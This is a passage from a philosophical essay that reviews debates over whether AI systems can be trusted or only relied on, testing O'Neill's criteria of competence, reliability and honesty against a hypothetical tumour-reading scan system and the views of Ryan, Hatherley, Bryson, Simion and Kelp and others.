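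The usual reply is that intermediaries can assess the evidence for everyone else. Few airline passengers could inspect an engine, so they rely on people who can. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents independent AI assurance as a means of "demonstrating the trustworthiness of AI systems". Liu and colleagues show how useful an intermediary can be, since few patients or hospital managers would have worked out that the forms mattered more than the computer. They also found that tools for diagnosing abdominal pain performed markedly better when their own developers evaluated them, which is a good argument for having outsiders do it.

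However, intermediaries can't assess evidence that nobody has collected. Of the 15 studies that Liu and colleagues examined for effects on patients, only the Wellwood trial met their standards. Independent assessors are also hard to find, because the people who understand a specialised system have often worked on it. Wellwood co-wrote the review with nine others. His involvement does not seem to have made the review more lenient, since it corrects his trial's figures, but a suspicious reader would have to take that on trust.

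The public still needs a way to tell good intermediaries from bad ones, which is O'Neill's problem of who checks the auditors. An assessor who depends on AI companies for fees has a reason to please them. The man who distrusts the police may have no more reason to trust an assessor they chose, even an expert one. He might reasonably want people he already trusts to help choose the assessor, and some power to stop the police using the tool if it fails.

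### Similar language in policy

Some writers on medical ethics draw on O'Neill by name when they discuss whether doctors should follow an AI tool's advice. Policy documents are often linked to her work only through Spiegelhalter, or merely resemble it. A Health Education England report on AI in health care, for example, lists his article among its references. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance for Models* takes the standards for Britain's official statistics, which are grouped under trustworthiness, quality and value, and applies them to models, including machine-learning models. Barrington, Baseley and Hodge, who wrote the guidance, thank Spiegelhalter for his comments, but this is not evidence that O'Neill was involved.

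The same regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, promotes "intelligent transparency", a phrase Spiegelhalter also uses. But it wants public bodies to be transparent in this way so that they "build trust and confidence", a goal O'Neill tells them to drop. Others state that goal without using O'Neill's vocabulary. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) presents a Tony Blair Institute paper which warns that a lack of public trust in AI will undermine the British government's plans for growth.

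Two recent documents come closer to O'Neill's position. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, though that distinction is common and may not come from O'Neill. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) says that AI agents that supply people with knowledge should be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong and "epistemically virtuous". It bases the last requirement on work by John Hardwig and other philosophers, who hold that anyone inviting trust in their testimony should be sincere, honest and conscientious. This goes further than Spiegelhalter, who tests whether an algorithm's claims are accurate and well calibrated but does not require the algorithm to have virtues.

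## Whether machines can be trusted at all

Spiegelhalter's tests can show how often an algorithm is right. Several philosophers think that no test result could make an algorithm trustworthy, because trust requires something that machines lack, though they disagree about what that is.

To compare their arguments, suppose a hospital uses a computer system to read chest scans for tumours. This scan reader misses fewer tumours than the hospital's radiologists, raises fewer false alarms, and gives well-calibrated probabilities. It has no motives, not even a wish for the patient to live. Can the patient trust it, or only rely on it?

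### Goodwill and blame

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises his argument. Ryan thinks that people who trust another party are confident that it will do something, believe it is competent, are vulnerable to it, and may feel betrayed if it fails. Accounts of trust differ over why they expect it to succeed. On a rational account, they predict what it will do from its past behaviour, and its motives don't matter. On an affective account, they expect it to act out of goodwill towards them. On a normative account, they expect it to honour a commitment, and can hold it responsible if it doesn't.

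The AI that reads scans can be trusted only on the rational account, which Ryan considers mere reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, and would be disappointed if he didn't, but he can't betray them because they never trusted him. Ryan criticizes the HLEG, and wants people to say "reliable AI" or drop the phrase "trustworthy AI".

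O'Neill's question "To do what?" suggests a different view of the employer. His staff might trust him to pay them properly while the law is in force, but they would be unwise to trust him with a promotion decision that nobody checks. On this view, his motive matters because it helps them predict when he will stop behaving well. Goodwill is then one kind of evidence that a person is trustworthy, and other evidence can sometimes replace it.

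Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. He imagines a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again, whereas a man with a chronic illness trusts the GP who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley explains the difference by drawing on philosophers who say that trust involves a belief about the other person's motives, such as her goodwill. Machines have no motives, so he thinks trusting one is like trusting the sun to rise.

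I don't think the burglar shows this.

The homeowner has never told him that she will be out, so she wouldn't break her word by staying at home. That is enough to explain why he doesn't trust her, whatever her feelings towards him. The philosopher Katherine Hawley built an account of trustworthiness on this idea. In her account, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, whatever her motives. O'Neill suggests a similar view when she refers to people "acting as they say that they will".

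Hatherley has a better argument about blame. A patient's trust places an obligation on her doctor, and she can blame a doctor who lets her down. If the scan reader misses a tumour and she dies, her family will blame the software's designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, and blaming the software itself would be pointless.

Hatherley also has a practical worry. If the scan reader outperforms the radiologists, they ought to defer to it, and patients will depend less on people who can care about them. That would be a loss even if every patient lived longer. But he doesn't cite O'Neill, and he considers only trust between people, setting aside trust in institutions, which is most of what she writes about.

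### Accountability instead of trust

Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that nobody can trust AI and nobody should need to. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. Software does not qualify because it is not a person's peer. Her definition is too narrow, since a small child trusts her parents and a patient trusts a surgeon who knows far more.

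Bryson's second claim, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that engineers can build AI so that people know how likely it is to do its task, and can keep records of who wrote the code, what data they used and how they tested it. After each fatal crash of a driverless car, she says, the world knew within a week what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. Courts can then hold the company to account. She warns that companies will otherwise escape liability by blaming a system's "autonomy", and that an AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company".

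Bryson doesn't mention O'Neill, though they agree that people who have proof don't need trust. But the patient has no proof. She can't read the scan reader's logs, and even a very low error rate leaves her with some risk. She has to trust whoever keeps the records and whoever inspects them, so accountability moves her trust from the machine to people. Bryson might be happy with that. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, quote Bryson's conclusion that AI should be a means of "increasing the trustworthiness of our institutions and ourselves".

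### Responding to trust

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al (2023) sets out some obvious replies to the objections so far and tries to refute them. One reply is that some people do feel trust towards AI. Another is that people trust animals and institutions, which aren't human. A third is that trust in AI may be a distinct relationship, which philosophers shouldn't judge by the standards of human friendship.

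Pepijn Al bases his answer on what trust is for. Drawing on the philosophers Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, he says that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable, but can do so only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. In his view, animals and institutions can respond in this way, but narrow AI, which does one limited job, cannot. He concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and answer for it.

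If a patient tells a radiologist that she is frightened and is counting on him, he may look at the scan again. An AI scan reader will give the same answer whatever she says. That may be an advantage for this task, because a reader that took more care over patients who trusted it would be worse for the others. Responsiveness matters more when somebody has to break bad news to her or decide with her what to do next.

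Pepijn Al and Ryan both limit their arguments to narrow AI. A general-purpose chatbot does change its answer when a user says she is depending on it. The chatbot is a harder case than the scan reader because it may be responding to her trust or only to her words.

### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) reject the assumption that trustworthiness needs a human psychology. They cite O'Neill's 2018 article to support the claim that good trust matches the trustworthiness of its recipient. The rest of their function-based account is their own.

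They begin by defining trustworthiness in general as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, is strongly disposed to feed and watch the children. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition has to be.

Next, Simion and Kelp need obligations that a machine can have, and they find them in functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so it ought to work in a certain way, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Artefacts can have two sorts of function. A knife has a design function because its maker intended it to cut. It also has an etiological function, which comes from its history: people kept making knives because earlier ones cut well. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

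This priority lets them deal with bad design. Suppose the designers of another scan reader made it crash whenever it met an ordinary tumour. It would work as they intended but still be untrustworthy, since diagnostic systems continue to exist only because they find tumours. The accurate scan reader is trustworthy at finding tumours even though it has no motives.

The account also gives a reason for including a property in a list like the HLEG's or leaving it out. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system should explain itself, since a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. They think a diagnostic system needn't explain much to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. O'Neill could accept this as a claim about what makes the system trustworthy, but she would add that the patient still needs some evidence she can use to decide whether to trust it.

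One might doubt that having a function creates an obligation in the relevant sense. A heart "ought" to pump, but nobody blames it for a heart attack. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks this objection is uncharitable, because Simion and Kelp's account needs only the modest idea that functions set norms. That is fair, but such a norm can be violated without anyone being to blame, so Hatherley's point about responsibility still holds.

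Carter, who lists O'Neill's article in a footnote but doesn't argue with it, raises a different problem. Finding tumours is a representational function because the system succeeds by describing the world accurately. Many systems have other functions, such as writing useful code, in the case of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, or keeping people watching, in the case of YouTube's recommender. If every function counts, the recommender is highly trustworthy as long as people keep watching, even if it recommends conspiracy theories. If only representational functions count, neither AlphaCode nor the recommender qualifies, and the account makes far too many systems untrustworthy.

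Replying in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) choose to count every function. They say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. Similarly, they say, a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms may give people reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but Kelp and Simion don't think these norms affect how trustworthy it is.

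This answer is consistent and close to O'Neill's "To do what?", but it leaves out who is doing the trusting. The gang member's boss can trust him, but his victims can't, and YouTube has more reason than its viewers to want a system that keeps them watching. A hospital might keep a scan reader mainly because it flags harmless shadows, which lead to profitable follow-up scans. Kelp and Simion could say that diagnostic systems in general survive because they find tumours, so this one is malfunctioning. But if this type of scan reader has survived because of the profits, its history gives it a different function. The patient needs to know which function she is counting on, and the hospital may not tell her.

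Kelp and Simion also argue that a good theory should allow AI to be trustworthy now, since some systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors, and patients who don't trust them will lose out. This argument is weak because, although it would be useful if patients trusted accurate systems, that doesn't show that "trust" is the right word for what they need, rather than "reliance".

### A separate kind of trust

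Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, accept that AI has no goodwill or moral obligations, but propose that trust in AI and trust in humans are different notions with a common core. Both start from reliability, add an ethical requirement, and give some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and uncertain of the outcome. For AI, the ethical requirement includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They use this account to answer Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense", which depends on the assumption that trust in a machine must have the same basis as trust in a person.

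Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer. It can match or beat human specialists in tests, yet some of these systems do significantly worse on dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues take this to show that people want more than reliability. But for a patient with dark skin, the software is less reliable, and a careful tester would report results for dark skin separately. Their point about responsibility is more persuasive. The software could be equally accurate for all patients and still leave no one responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

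Once Zanotti and colleagues separate the two notions, much of their dispute with Ryan is about words, since both sides deny that AI can earn the trust people give one another. Pepijn Al is a more serious opponent because he argues that the purpose of trust is a reason to keep the human standard. Zanotti and colleagues don't cite O'Neill, and their notion covers much more than her three questions do.

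Durán and Pozzi, who survey the debate and don't cite O'Neill either, recommend settling whether a system is reliable before arguing about what else trust requires. But reliability is itself difficult to settle. Developers often explain an opaque program with a second, simpler one, but then somebody has to check that the second represents the first accurately, just as somebody has to check the auditors.

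As an alternative, Durán and Pozzi discuss computational reliabilism, which Durán helped develop. Its supporters judge an opaque system by its technical performance, its use of established science and other experts' scrutiny of its results. For example, BenevolentAI used its system to identify baricitinib, an existing drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team advised caution for them. The researchers could debate this risk without examining how the program worked. A system can still pass these checks and fail a particular patient, and Durán and Pozzi admit that evaluators may have only a few of the relevant indicators.

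Philosophers also disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain, given sound evidence from its past performance. Fan thinks the system's opacity rules out appropriate trust.

### Three questions for the scan reader

O'Neill's first two questions are fairly easy to ask of the scan reader. The hospital can judge its competence by checking which tumours it finds, and in which patients. To judge its reliability, the hospital can check whether it does as well next year, on a new scanner or after a software update.

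Honesty is the hardest standard to apply to a machine. A program that reads medical scans and reports a tumour in a healthy patient hasn't lied, because it has no intention to mislead. But dropping the question of honesty would leave patients with no protection against a company that knows its product fails on older scanners and doesn't disclose it.

The question has to go to the company and the hospital instead. The company should disclose the failures it knows about, and the hospital should tell patients how it uses the result and whether a doctor checks it. Fei Song similarly argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) that the technology must be reliable and the other agents involved must be trustworthy. However, Song expects goodwill from those agents, while O'Neill asks for honesty.

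Kelp and Simion object that a network of reliable machines and well-meaning people can still treat a group unjustly. This counts against Song's view more than O'Neill's, because good intentions don't guarantee competence. A hospital that has never checked how the scan reader performs on its poorer patients isn't competent to use it on them. Durán and Pozzi raise the difficulty that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. But an honest company can admit what it doesn't know, and a hospital can decide whether to accept the risk.

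Dividing the questions in this way works less well for a chatbot, which can give a patient a fluent but false account of her scan that nobody at the company intended or knew about. On O'Neill's narrow definition, nobody has deceived the patient, yet she is as badly misled as if somebody had. The company may be dishonest if it knows this happens often and hides it. If it doesn't know, the failure is incompetence, and O'Neill's list has no separate name for this kind.

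### Trust that goes beyond the evidence

A different objection concerns O'Neill's view of trust between people. She says that trust is valuable only when people place it in the trustworthy, and that they need evidence to do so. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) uses the case of a friend who says she is innocent of a crime, despite strong evidence against her, to show that the reasons for trusting someone can conflict. Trust that follows the evidence helps people get what they need from others, while trust that goes beyond it can express respect and keep a relationship alive.

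Simpson argues that trust is valuable for more than its results. An egoist could appreciate all of those results, since she gets more done when she can depend on other people, but she would be missing something important about living with them. Someone who gets his way by threats may find them more effective than trust, but he treats the other person as a tool. If Simpson's argument holds, O'Neill is wrong to say that trust has no value in itself.

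Simpson also cites many studies linking trust to good outcomes. People who say that most others can be trusted tend to be healthier and happier and to live longer, and countries with more of them tend to have stronger economic growth. These findings seem to conflict with O'Neill's view that "more trust" is a stupid aim, but people may be more trusting where others are more trustworthy, so the benefits could come from the trustworthiness. One of the studies also found that too much trust lowers a person's income.

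His main thesis is close to O'Neill's, and he isn't attacking her. He thinks trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy. The word "normally" allows exceptions such as the friend's case. O'Neill could reply that years of friendship are evidence too, and may outweigh what the police have found. This reply covers many cases, but not the person who knows the evidence is against her friend and stands by her anyway. It is hard to deny that her trust has some value, even if it turns out to be misplaced.

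In Ryan's political version of the problem, two countries that have always fought each other have no record that would justify trust, so they could never make peace if they relied on past behaviour alone. O'Neill has a better answer here, because a record isn't the only kind of evidence. Each side can make itself vulnerable in a small way, as her sock shop does with its returns policy, and give the other a reason to take the next step.

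The objection to her view is much weaker when the trusted party is a machine or a company. A friend may be hurt if someone asks for proof, and the friendship may suffer. The scan reader can't be hurt, and the company that sells it has no claim to a patient's loyalty. A patient who keeps believing the company despite the evidence against it gains nothing that would make up for a missed tumour.
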